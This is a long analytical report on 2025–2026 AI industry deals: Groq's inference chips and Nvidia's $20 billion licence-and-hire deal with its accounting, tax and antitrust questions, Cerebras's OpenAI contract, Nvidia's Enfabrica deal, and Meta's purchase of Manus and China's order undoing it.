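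LPUs look more promising when combined with GPUs. Usami and colleagues estimated the speed of a system in which an A100 GPU processes the prompt and sends the context cache to LPUs, which write the answer. For a prompt and an answer of 1,600 tokens each, their measurements imply about 22 seconds on the GPU alone, 9 seconds on the LPUs alone and 5 seconds for the combination, even over a fairly slow network. The combination would be faster than the GPU alone unless the prompt was roughly 50 times as long as the answer. They did not build such a system, and they note that there is no standard way to move the cache between the two kinds of chip. But the estimate helps explain why Groq's technology might be worth more to Nvidia than to a company without GPUs, and Nvidia later paired GPUs with LPUs in a product.

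### Why customers wanted faster answers

Speed had limited value when people mostly used chatbots for short answers. MLPerf, the standard industry benchmark, allows up to 200 milliseconds per token for a 70-billion-parameter model, or five tokens a second, which is close to reading speed.

Reasoning models changed this because they write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Bitar and colleagues cite data showing that these models generate two to ten times as many tokens as other models for the same prompt. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, the user waits 104 seconds for the answer to begin at 48 tokens a second, and 15 seconds at 330 tokens a second.

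AI agents increase the delay further, because each step usually depends on the previous one's result. An agent that takes 20 steps and writes 1,000 tokens in each would need about seven minutes at the slower speed and one minute at the faster, not counting the time its tools take. A programmer might wait one minute for a code change, but would probably start something else if it took seven.

*Nvidia's Groq bet* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that inference already accounted for more than 40% of AI-related revenue. He also called inference "really, really hard", because models now had to think before they answered. Huang had an interest in talking up the market because Nvidia sells chips for inference, so what customers pay is better evidence. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports that users pay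 premium prices for "fast modes" and that OpenAI and other developers were therefore evaluating chips from Cerebras and Groq.

A shortage of parts also made unusual designs more attractive. GPUs depend on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that are difficult to make. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that a shortage that began in 2025 would last until at least the end of 2027. LPUs don't use this memory or the scarce packaging that connects it to the processor, which could matter as much as speed to a buyer who couldn't get enough GPUs.

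### Rival chips

Google had been designing its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), for about a decade. It released the seventh generation, Ironwood, in November 2025, and Amazon began shipping its Trainium3 chip a month later. Like GPUs, TPUs use high-bandwidth memory and handle both training and inference, so they compete with GPUs more directly than LPUs do. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars.

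Cerebras's design is closer to Groq's. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimetres across, into many chips, but Cerebras uses almost the whole wafer as one. Bitar and colleagues list 900,000 small processor cores on it, each with its own SRAM, totalling about 44 GB. Two wafers could therefore hold the weights that would fill 305 LPUs, and much of the data could stay on the wafers.

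OpenAI became Cerebras's most important customer. They began talking in August 2025, after Cerebras showed that OpenAI's open models ran more efficiently on its hardware than on GPUs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI signs US$10 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras*. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to use 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity, to be built in stages through 2028. The purpose was faster responses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026). By April the agreement was worth more than $20 billion and could expand to 2 gigawatts, according to Futurum's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*. The $20 billion was about 40 times Cerebras's 2025 revenue.

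Cerebras went public in May 2026 and has since signed deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft. Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, reports that it had a $26 billion backlog of orders at the end of September, much of it from OpenAI. Its adjusted revenue for the quarter was $230.9 million, up 70% from a year earlier, but it was still losing money. At that rate of revenue, it would take 28 years to fill the backlog, so the company has to grow very quickly to deliver on time.

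Ma and Patterson doubt that chips can rely on SRAM alone. They write that language models soon outgrew the memory on Cerebras's and Groq's chips, and that both companies later had to add conventional memory. Both researchers work for Google, which makes a competing chip, but the arithmetic supports their point about capacity. OpenAI's order shows that a large customer will accept this drawback for speed. OpenAI was also spreading its risk, since it was designing its own chips with Broadcom and had a deal with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, according to The Decoder.

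### Nvidia and Enfabrica

Faster chips help little if they spend their time waiting for data from one another. A large model runs on many GPUs that have to exchange data for every token, and training can involve tens of thousands. If each GPU in a group of 10,000 spends a fifth of its time waiting, the group does only the work of 8,000. A better network could recover up to 2,000 GPUs' worth of work.

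Enfabrica, a Silicon Valley start-up, designed networking chips to reduce this waiting. In an ordinary data centre, data leaves a server through a network card and passes through separate switches. According to Blackwood, in *Rochan Sankar joins Nvidia networking team*, Enfabrica's chip combines the card and the switch and also lets processors share a pool of memory. Data then passes through fewer devices. For inference, the shared memory could hold context caches that do not fit on the GPUs, although it would be slower than the GPUs' own memory.

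In September 2025 Nvidia paid more than $900 million in cash and shares to license Enfabrica's technology and hire its chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and other employees. Reuters, citing CNBC, reported the deal about a week after it closed, when Sankar was already at Nvidia. Nvidia had already invested in Enfabrica, as Microsoft had in Inflection before their deal. Shibu (2025) writes in *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia* that Nvidia took part in a $125 million funding round for the start-up in 2023. If the licence was non-exclusive, the deal needed no merger filing. Three months later Nvidia made the same kind of deal with Groq for more than twenty times the price.

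## December 2025: Nvidia's licence from Groq

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology and hire Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Groq would remain independent under Simon Edwards, previously its finance chief, and would keep GroqCloud, the service through which customers run models on its chips.

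The announcement did not give a price. Alex Davis told CNBC that the deal was worth $20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025). Davis runs Disruptive, the investment firm that led Groq's latest funding round. Groq had raised $750 million in that round three months earlier, at a valuation of $6.9 billion (Groq, 2025). Davis's figure is 2.9 times that valuation, although Nvidia bought no shares. The September investors had put in enough for about 11% of the company, and 11% of $20 billion is $2.2 billion, almost three times what they invested.

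### Who received the $20 billion

Later reports, including Kitson (2026), *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation*, gave $17 billion for the same deal. Both figures are right. Nvidia owed Groq about $17 billion for the licence and gave the staff it hired about $3 billion in restricted shares, which they collect only if they stay. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 '그록 우회 인수' 소송전…주주들 "수십억달러 손실*, takes this split from a lawsuit over the deal. Nvidia's annual report for the year to 25 January 2026 supports the $17 billion figure, recording $13.0 billion paid at closing and $4 billion due within a year.

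| Payment | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| At closing | $13.0 billion | Groq |
| Within a year, including interest | $4 billion | Groq |
| Restricted Nvidia shares | About $3 billion | Staff who moved |

Groq passed most of its money on to shareholders, who also kept their shares. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), they were to receive about 85% at once, 10% in mid-2026 and the rest at the end of that year. The timing fits Nvidia's accounts better than the percentages do, since 85% of $17 billion is about $14.5 billion and Nvidia had paid only $13 billion. Groq may have added its own cash, or the percentages may have been approximate.

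Groq's staff did much better than Windsurf's had in July. Those who moved to Nvidia received cash for their vested shares, and Nvidia replaced their unvested shares, priced at the $20 billion valuation, with its own stock. About 50 people received cash for all their shares, including unvested ones. Those who stayed at Groq also received cash for their vested shares, plus an interest in the remaining company. Groq waived the one-year vesting cliff for recent hires, whose counterparts at Windsurf had received nothing from Google's deal.

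Reports of how many people moved are hard to reconcile. Axios' sources expected about 90% of Groq's employees to go, while 권 puts the number at 150 to 200 engineers. If both are right and only engineers moved, Groq had about 170 to 220 employees, which seems low for a company that had raised $3.3 billion and ran its own data centres. 권's figure probably leaves out non-engineers, though fewer people may also have moved than Axios' sources expected.

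In October 2026, Joshua Rubin and Benjamin Serebrin, two engineers who had left Groq before the deal but still held shares, sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'* names the defendants as Groq's directors and a former officer. The engineers allege that the board held no shareholder vote and ran no process to get the best price. 金融界's *Groq遭起诉* (2026) reports that they also say the price left out the future growth of Groq's technology and its value in combination with Nvidia's. Groq replied that the suit is baseless and that the deal gave investors and employees considerable value.

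Delaware law requires a shareholder vote before a company sells substantially all its assets. The board can answer that a non-exclusive licence isn't a sale, since Groq still owns its patents and can license them to others. The same argument takes these deals outside the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) merger notification system. Its weakness in both cases is that few of the people who could develop the technology further are still at Groq.

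The complaint about tax is easier to quantify. A licence fee is taxable income for the company before any of it reaches the shareholders. At the federal rate of 21%, the tax on $17 billion would be almost $3.6 billion, before any deduction for Groq's past losses. Nvidia gains from the same structure because it can deduct the $14.4 billion of the price that it recorded as goodwill. At 21%, that will save it about $3 billion over the years. A company that buys shares normally gets no such deduction. Groq's board therefore had good reason to ask for a higher price for a deal in this form.

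### What Nvidia recorded

Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that accountants cannot assign to separately identifiable assets. Suppose someone pays $1 million for a restaurant whose equipment and lease are worth $300,000. The other $700,000 is goodwill, which may reflect well-trained cooks, a good reputation, the buyer's plan to supply the kitchen from their own farm, or overpayment.

Nvidia recorded $14.4 billion of goodwill and $2.5 billion of developed technology from the Groq deal, so goodwill was 85% of the $16.9 billion total. The total is slightly below $17 billion because part of the later $4 billion counts as interest. Nvidia's goodwill from all its acquisitions before that fiscal year was $5.2 billion.

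Nvidia's accounts do not show how much it paid for Groq's technology and how much for its people. They list $2.5 billion for the technology and $14.4 billion of goodwill, which Nvidia attributes mainly to "the workforce and future development of the licensed technology" without dividing it between the two. The workforce is included in goodwill because accounting rules do not allow a company that buys a business to list the staff as a separate asset. Future development includes whatever Nvidia expects to earn by combining Groq's designs with its own processors, networks and customers.

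The $2.5 billion is also a narrow measure of the technology, because Nvidia valued it at what it would cost to recreate. For example, 500 engineers at $1 million a year each would cost that much over five years. This method takes little account of what the technology might earn, or of the advantage of having it now instead of in five years. If Nvidia expects an extra $10 billion of profit from early sales, it will be willing to pay a higher price, and the increase appears as goodwill.

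Goodwill also leaves out some of what the people cost. The $3 billion of restricted shares counts as pay for future work, so it is expensed over the years in which the staff earn it. Divided among 150 to 200 engineers, the goodwill comes to $72–96 million each and the restricted shares to $15–20 million each. Google's recruits from Windsurf averaged about $30 million in pay. Nvidia is unlikely to have valued Groq's engineers at about three times as much as Google valued Windsurf's and then paid them less, so most of the goodwill probably reflects something other than their labour.

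### Why the accounts do not settle the legal question

Nvidia could record goodwill only because it treated the deal as the purchase of a business. A company that buys a single asset, such as a patent, assigns the whole price to that asset. Under the test in Nvidia's report, a deal is an asset purchase if substantially all the value lies in one identifiable asset or a group of similar ones. Groq's technology made up only 15% of the value. Accounting rules define a business combination as a deal in which the buyer gains control of a business, and a team together with the technology it works on can qualify as a business.

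Accounting rules exist to show investors where the money went, so this accounting treatment need not be an admission that Nvidia took over Groq. FTC staff do not count a non-exclusive licence or hiring as an acquisition under the HSR Act, and Nvidia's report is consistent with that reading. In it, Nvidia states that it bought no equity, customer contracts or existing products, and the cash flow statement lists Groq separately from the $1.5 billion that Nvidia spent on acquisitions.

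The accounts could still be useful evidence. In the Inflection case, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority asked whether Microsoft had obtained more than it could have bought piece by piece, and goodwill estimates something very similar. In the United States, the accounts support Fridman's argument that a buyer acquires a start-up's know-how by hiring its team. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department was already examining by September 2026 whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid review. But a judge who accepted that Nvidia had bought a business would still have to decide whether the purchase harmed competition, which goodwill does not measure.

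### From licence to product

Nvidia announced a chip based on Groq's technology, the Groq 3 LPU, on 16 March 2026, twelve weeks after the deal. Designing a new processor usually takes years, so Groq's engineers must have done most of the work before Nvidia paid. Nvidia sells the chip in a liquid-cooled rack of 256, called the Groq 3 LPX.

Each chip has 500 MB of fast on-chip memory (SRAM), about twice as much as the first generation, according to CBINEWS's *推理芯片初创公司Groq融资6.5亿美元，加速云平台扩张* (2026). A rack therefore holds 128 GB. It could store the 70 GB model from the earlier comparison on 140 chips, compared with 305 of the old design. Each chip has 92 links to other processors, with a combined speed of about 1.3 TB a second in each direction, more than five times that of the original. The new design automatically corrects drift between the chips' clocks, which would otherwise disrupt the LPUs'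 fixed schedule.

Nvidia's main change was to pair the LPUs with its Rubin GPUs. Deutscher (2026), in *AI cloud operator Groq raises $350M more in funding*, explains how the two divide the work. A language model has many layers, each with two parts. The attention part determines which earlier pieces of text matter for the next token. The feed-forward part contains much of what the model learned in training and does a large share of the arithmetic. In the new system, the GPUs can handle attention while the LPUs run the feed-forward part.

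This division solves much of the LPU's memory problem. The context cache, which grows with every user and every page of text, is used only by the attention part, so it can stay in the GPUs' much larger memory. The feed-forward weights stay the same size however many people use the model. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, they make up about 56 billion of the 70 billion parameters and, at one byte each, would fit on 113 of the new chips, less than half a rack.

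The disadvantage is that data has to travel between the two kinds of chip twice for every layer of the model, once in each direction. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so each token would require 160 transfers. If a transfer takes one microsecond, the total delay is 0.16 milliseconds per token. At ten microseconds it is 1.6 milliseconds, more than the 0.9 milliseconds that first-generation LPUs needed to read the weights of a model that size. The arrangement therefore depends on a very fast connection. Nvidia is well placed to provide one because it designs both chips, the network between them, and Dynamo, the software that decides which chip does which part of the work. Groq had no GPUs to pair with its LPUs.

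An LPU can also run the small model that predicts tokens for a larger one to check, and it can speed up mixture-of-experts models.

There is less evidence about how much faster the system is in use. A press release from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) says the new processor speeds up AI work "by up to 35 times", but this maximum does not come from an independent test. The tests at Argonne National Laboratory covered only first-generation LPUs. Those chips were slow to process prompts, a problem the new system should avoid by using GPUs for that step. Its advantage will probably still vary a great deal with text length and the number of users, as it did for the older chips.

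Nvidia was shipping racks by August 2026, according to Deutscher. Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA (NVDA)’s $20 Billion Groq Bet Goes Live This Year* cites a CNBC report that the LPX was in full production and that Nebius, which rents out AI computing power, would install it later in the year alongside Rubin GPUs. Reports name one other customer, Groq.

### Groq as a cloud company

According to Dina (2026) in *Groq’s $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia*, the deal left Groq with its data centres and software but in need of a new purpose. Groq decided to concentrate on renting out computing power. By June 2026 Adam Winter, who had been at the company for years, had replaced Edwards as chief executive, and Davis was chairman. Groq then raised $650 million from Disruptive, the hedge fund Infinitum and existing shareholders. That was less than 4% of what Nvidia had agreed to pay for the licence six months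 earlier.

In the June announcement, Groq (2026) reported 13 data centres on several continents and more than five million developers using its service. It also said it believed its engineering team was the only one in the world with experience of operating LPUs at scale. If that is true, Nvidia hired the people who design LPUs but left behind many of those who operate them, which would help explain how Groq could continue to serve customers after losing so many engineers.

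On 17 August Groq (2026) announced another $350 million in funding at a valuation of $3.5 billion, again led by Disruptive. It called this a Series A, the usual name for a start-up's first large funding round, although Groq was ten years old. Dina (2026) notes in *Groq closes $350M Series A at $3.5bn evaluation* that the valuation was about half that of September 2025. If the $3.5 billion includes the cash from both 2026 rounds, investors valued the rest of the business at about $2.5 billion. That valuation is hard to reconcile with the claim in the engineers' lawsuit that the deal left shareholders with little more than a shell. But Groq's management and plans had changed since December, so the August valuation gives only a rough estimate of what the business was worth just after the Nvidia deal.

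Nvidia planned to take part in the August round, subject to the usual closing conditions, according to *Groq Raises $350M to Expand AI Cloud With NVIDIA Infrastructure* (Ticong, 2026). Nvidia would then be Groq's licensee, supplier and part-owner. *Groq Raises $350 Million Series A At $3.5 Billion Valuation* (Pulse 2.0) reports that Groq intends to grow from 54 megawatts of computing capacity to more than 200 during 2027. Some of the new equipment will be LPX racks, which are based on Groq's own invention but which Groq will pay Nvidia for. Deutscher described Groq as already using them in August, but in October *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* (Downing, 2026) still called their deployment a plan.

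GroqCloud therefore still competes with companies that rent out AI computing, but Groq no longer offers customers a way to avoid Nvidia. Groq's plans now include training, which LPUs cannot do, and Deutscher expects it to use Nvidia's GPUs for that.

OpenAI was evaluating Groq's chips, according to Shan and colleagues, and was among the customers Groq might have supplied. It signed its contract with Cerebras the month after Nvidia's deal. By then, a customer that wanted the next generation of Groq's technology would have to buy it from Nvidia.

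### Why Nvidia paid so much

Nvidia made a profit of $120 billion in the fiscal year of the deal, so the licence cost it about 52 days' profit. It spent $18.5 billion on research and development that year and estimated that recreating Groq's technology would have cost $2.5 billion, so it could have afforded to design its own version of the chip.

The simplest reason not to do so is time. If Nvidia would have needed three years to develop an equivalent chip, the extra $14.4 billion comes to $4.8 billion for each year saved. Nvidia keeps about 71 cents of each dollar of sales after the direct cost of its products, so it would need about $6.8 billion of additional sales a year to cover that, or only 3% of its revenue. A much longer delay, even in a small part of the market, could have cost Nvidia more than the deal did, especially as it tries to release new data-centre systems every year.

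Nvidia's products also had a gap, because some customers wanted faster answers than its GPUs could economically provide. OpenAI's order from Cerebras showed how much business meeting that demand could bring. Nvidia released an LPU product almost immediately and designed it to work with its latest GPUs, which is strong evidence that it wanted to use the technology.

A shortage of engineers explains less of the price. The $3 billion in restricted shares was the part meant to keep them at Nvidia, and the licence cost more than five times as much. Microsoft's whole deal with Inflection, which included legal protection for the people it hired, was worth $650 million. But the engineers and the technology were probably worth more together, because Nvidia would have struggled to improve the LPU and its compiler without the people who understood them.

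The deal also removed a rival. Warren's office argues that other companies have much less reason to license Groq's technology now that Nvidia employs the people who were improving it. This seems right, because a competitor could still obtain the existing designs but would need a new team to develop them, and Nvidia would already be selling the next version. The 3% calculation applies equally to sales that Nvidia would otherwise have lost to Groq, so we cannot tell from the price alone whether Nvidia was paying for a new product or for less competition.

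Removing Groq did not give Nvidia control of fast inference, because Cerebras remained independent and won the largest known order. If Nvidia had only wanted to stop competition, it might also have shelved the technology. It seems more likely that Nvidia wanted the product and the time it saved, and the loss of a competitor was at least a welcome consequence. Nvidia's internal documents might show whether it ever considered taking the licence but leaving the staff at Groq, which would have filled the gap in its range and kept a competitor in the market. Its motives matter most under the HSR rule against avoidance, and less under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, where the test depends on a deal's effects.

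## December 2025 to August 2026: Meta's purchase of Manus and its reversal

Five days after Groq announced its licence to Nvidia, Meta bought Manus outright for between $2 billion and $3 billion. Manus, a Singapore company with Chinese founders, sold an AI agent for general office work. On 27 April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the two companies to undo the deal, and by 1 September Manus was independent again.

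### An agent built on other companies' models

A user can ask Manus in one sentence to compare twenty competitors' prices. The agent writes a plan, opens a browser on a virtual computer in the cloud, visits their websites, copies the prices into a common format and returns a spreadsheet. At each step, Manus's software sends a language model the goal, the plan and the latest results. The model chooses the next action, such as opening a page or running code, and the software carries it out.

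When Manus launched in March 2025, it used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a model it had not trained, and open-source tools such as Browser Use, according to The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025). It also rented its computers from Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2025).

Manus built the software around the model, known as a harness. After thirty steps, an agent's history may include dozens of web pages. Sending all of it to the model each time is slow and expensive, but if the harness leaves out too much, the model loses track of the task. Sacra reports that Manus 1.5, released in October 2025, cut the average task from 15 minutes to under four, though faster models may explain some of that. A new harness in September 2026 used 23% fewer tokens and cost 32% less to run than the previous one in one of the company's own tests, according to Wallstreetcn's *Manus 独立后首次大更新，发布 2.0 版本，推出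 Personal Agent 应用 Cue*.

Manus charged customers $19 to $199 a month. Sacra's *Manus at $90M/year* estimates that annualized revenue reached $90 million within five months of launch, with Japan, the Middle East and the United States as the biggest markets. According to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, Manus reported in December 2025 that it had $100 million in annual recurring revenue, which normally counts only subscriptions, and total sales at a rate of $125 million a year. It had 105 employees.

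### What a buyer gets without a model

An agent company without its own model has to pay a supplier for every token. By December 2025, Manus had reportedly processed 147 trillion tokens. Its total revenue by then was probably no more than about $100 million, because sales had only just reached an annual rate of $125 million. At an average price of 70 cents per million tokens, the models would have cost Manus about the same amount. The real average may have been much lower, since suppliers discount text that a model has already processed, but an efficient harness still matters to such a company's profits.

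The supplier may also be a competitor. Anthropic sells its own agents, and Windsurf had already had trouble getting Anthropic's latest models. But Manus did not have to pay for training, and it could switch suppliers if another released a better model. Meta had less reason to worry about relying on a supplier because it was developing its own models and could eventually have run Manus on them.

Meta therefore got a working product, the harness, paying customers and a team that had built all this quickly. Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, was to report to Meta's chief operating officer and not to Alexandr Wang. The Decoder took this as a sign that Meta saw Manus more as a product than as a research project. Meta could also offer the agent to billions of people on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, an audience Manus could not have reached by itself.

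Most reports put the price of the company itself at $2 billion to $2.5 billion, or between 16 and 20 times annual sales. OpenAI had agreed to pay about 37 times sales for Windsurf, which also relied on other companies' models. Another $500 million was reportedly set aside to keep Manus's staff, or almost $5 million each. That is about a sixth of the total, whereas about half of Google's spending on the Windsurf deal went to the people it hired. Meta seems to have valued Manus's business more than Google valued Windsurf's, though Manus's founders and staff presumably also received part of the purchase price as shareholders.

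### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao founded Butterfly Effect, the company behind Manus, in 2022. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that gave users access to several language models. By 2024 Monica had more than ten million users and was profitable. The company's early investors included the Chinese technology company Tencent and the venture firm ZhenFund. Engineers at a Beijing company called Butterfly Effect developed the first version of Manus, and a Singapore company with the same name later became its official developer.

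In April 2025, soon after Manus launched, the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company at a reported valuation of about $500 million. The US Treasury then examined whether the investment broke American limits on funding Chinese AI companies. The founders moved to Singapore in May, and by July they had disbanded their team in China. They also turned down money from Chinese local governments and dropped a plan with Alibaba for a Chinese version of Manus.

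Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, writes that the move got Manus round both American restrictions on investment and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026) reports that Chinese state media later criticised the avoidance of Chinese limits as "bathing" before going overseas. They meant that the company had washed off its Chinese identity to avoid regulation.

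Meta opened talks with Manus in mid-December 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg wanted to finish before the new year. Manus announced the deal on 29 December. Meta said that no Chinese ownership interests would remain in the company (Fortune, *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’*, 2025) and that Manus would end its services and operations in China. These promises addressed the likely objections in Washington, but they also showed Beijing that China was about to lose a company some of its officials had praised as proof of the country's strength in AI.

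### The order of 27 April 2026

On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce said it would assess whether the deal complied with rules on export control, technology transfer, investment abroad, data transfer and cross-border mergers. In March the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country. The ministry said it was not aware of this, but *Lianhe Zaobao* later reported that Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had both been under exit restrictions.

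The decision came from a different authority, the office that reviews foreign investment for national security risks. It is part of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency. The office prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project", as Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates it, and told the parties to revoke the deal. The decision was one sentence long and gave no reasons. *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026), a memo by the law firm O'Melveny, says that no one had used the security review rules to reverse a completed deal before.

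The rules, which date from 2021, require a filing before a foreign investor takes control of a business in certain sensitive fields, including important information technology and internet services. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, explains that control includes owning more than half the shares, holding a smaller stake with enough votes to influence decisions, or otherwise materially influencing the company's management, staff, finances or technology. A review can take 105 working days in three stages, or longer in special cases. If the office prohibits a deal that has already closed, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

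A security decision is final under Chinese law, so Meta could not appeal. Until then, companies can negotiate by consulting the office before they file, changing their plans during the review, or accepting conditions in return for approval. Chambers infers that the order probably followed failed talks. This is plausible because many weeks passed between the ministry's announcement and the order, but neither side has published an account of any talks.

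Technology export was probably a concern but does not seem to have been the legal basis for the reversal. Zhou argues that Manus developed its algorithms and methods for coordinating models largely in China, and that transferring them abroad might have needed approval. Chambers points out that the relevant entry in China's export catalogue covers AI interfaces designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. Manus sold mainly to foreigners, so the entry may not have applied to it, and no authority has publicly found that it did.

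According to O'Melveny, Chinese officials had a practical reason to choose the security review. Export and data rules do not let them cancel a change of ownership. Chinese merger law might have allowed it, but the competition authority would have needed evidence of harm to competition and would have had to publish its reasoning. The security office could act faster and did not have to explain its decision.

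### How China reached a Singapore company

Meta, an American company, had bought Manus, a Singaporean company that had closed its Chinese offices months earlier. But China's Foreign Investment Law covers investment "directly or indirectly" within China, and Chambers reconstructs the argument for applying it to the purchase. Manus began as the work of a Beijing company, in which Xiao still held 28% in early 2025. The product, technology and team then moved to Singapore but remained essentially the same business. The office ordered the parties to reverse the purchase of a "project" rather than shares in a named company, so it could treat the whole history as one matter and Meta's purchase as an indirect investment in something Chinese.

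The last step is weak. The rules cover investing in China and buying the shares or assets of a domestic enterprise, and it is unclear what enterprise in China Meta took control of. If a product's origin alone were enough, China could claim authority over any company whose founders once wrote its code in Beijing, however long ago they left. Chambers acknowledges that the decision does not identify the legal link or say how strong a connection has to be. Nobody can appeal the decision, so no court will settle the question.

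Other governments also intervene in cross-border deals, sometimes after they close. The Chinese company ByteDance bought the American video app Musical.ly in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. But TikTok had American users, data and operations, so its connection to the United States was much more obvious. The US Supreme Court also heard TikTok's challenge to a later divestment law and gave its reasons for upholding it.

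China could enforce its order without help from a court in Singapore or the United States. The founders were Chinese citizens who for a time could not leave the country, and several of the original investors did business there. Meta said in April that the purchase had "complied fully with applicable law", but it carried out the order.

### Separating the two companies

Meta and Manus had integrated substantially in four months. Meta had put Manus's agent technology into products including Instagram, and some Manus employees had access to Meta's offices and corporate accounts in Singapore, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026). Meta had also shared tools and data with Manus.

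Sacra reports that by 11 June Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus and cut Manus's staff off from Meta's internal systems. Meta had also told its own employees to phase out Manus, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.

Separating users' data took longer. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026), published on 11 August, warned that everything certain users had generated since 29 December 2025 would be deleted. They had until the morning of 23 August, Singapore time, to back it up, and could restore it two days later. Manus said only that regulations in "specific jurisdictions" required this. The purpose may have been to remove everything from the period of Meta's ownership and let users restore their own files. On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founders.

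The founders first tried to raise $1 billion for a buyback, according to Stan. Later in June, the early Chinese investors were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). The investors included Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of Sequoia Capital. By July, the plan was for Manus to remain a Singapore company, with Tencent as its largest shareholder but not a majority owner, according to TMTPost's *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东*.

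A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao in October that the investors had bought the shares and that Meta had got its money back. On 8 October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million in new funding. Boyu Capital, a Chinese private equity firm, and the investment firm IDG led the round, which valued Manus at $4 billion.

| Date | Event | Value of Manus | Annualized revenue | Value divided by revenue |
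|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Meta's purchase | $2 billion to $2.5 billion | $125 million | 16 to 20 |
| June 2026 | Planned buyback | $2 billion | About $450 million | 4.4 |
| October 2026 | New funding, excluding the cash raised | About $3.5 billion | About $450 million (June) | 7.8 |

The June revenue figure is Sacra's estimate and falls within the $400 million to $500 million range reported in *Manus original investors seek to buy back AI startup from Meta* (2026). If the investors did pay $2 billion, their shares were worth about 75% more within a few months. Meta was under orders to sell and had few possible buyers, so it sold a company whose sales had more than tripled for roughly what it had paid. It is unclear how much of the growth was due to Meta, since demand for agents was rising quickly anyway.

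Manus now depends on Chinese investors, the reverse of what Meta promised in December. Its overseas headquarters is still in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised on the day of the funding announcement were in Beijing. It is developing a version for China that will use Chinese models. On 28 September it released Manus 2.0 for foreign customers, together with Cue, a personal agent with its own email address, phone number and digital wallet. 华侨网's *Manus重新布局中国市场，创始人发文* (2026) reports that products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork did not yet exist when Xiao's team built the first Manus. Manus now competes with many similar agents, including one from its investor Tencent.

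### Meta's own agent

Meta increased its own work on agents after the purchase failed, according to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That work produced Muse, the agent that briefly led Apple's app rankings. *Manus 推新款 AI 代理與平台 Cue 再戰 AI 市場* (林, 2026) dates Muse's release to early September, just over four months after the Chinese order and within days of Manus's return to independence.

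The quick success of Muse suggests that Meta did not need to own Manus to have a popular agent. Meta's AI lab had been recruiting researchers since the summer of 2025, and Meta could promote an agent to people who already used its apps. By late 2026 many companies knew how to build a harness, so Manus's early lead was worth less than a year before. Meta still lost a business with about $450 million in annual revenue, and a download ranking does not show whether people will pay for Muse or keep using it.

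Meta may also have learned from Manus, because it had access to the team and its software for more than five months before the June split. There is no public evidence that Muse contains Manus's code or copies its design, but some influence would be hard to rule out.

### What the companies could not give back

Meta could return the shares and delete the files, but it could not erase what its employees had learned. An engineer at Meta who had seen how Manus's harness kept some web pages in the model's context and summarised others could write something similar from memory after the split. There would be no copied file to find, and even the engineer might not know which ideas came from Manus. The same problem applies to what Meta learned about Manus's customers and costs, and to what Manus's staff learned about Meta's plans.

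In other ways this deal was unusually easy to reverse. Manus had kept its name, subscription service and Singapore company, and its founders had stayed together. Staff had a business to return to, and investors were willing to pay for it. A licence-and-hire deal would be harder to undo, because the start-up left behind usually has new leaders and different plans. Chinese officials also had power over Manus's founders that an American court would not have over engineers who preferred to stay with their new employer.

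### Other founders with Chinese ties

Before April 2026, moving to Singapore looked like a way for Chinese founders to raise American money and later sell to an American company. The order makes such a sale much riskier. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes the order as the first publicly confirmed use of China's security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal, and warns American venture funds that own shares in companies of Chinese origin. A fund that expects to sell to a company like Meta will pay less for its stake if Beijing might cancel the sale.

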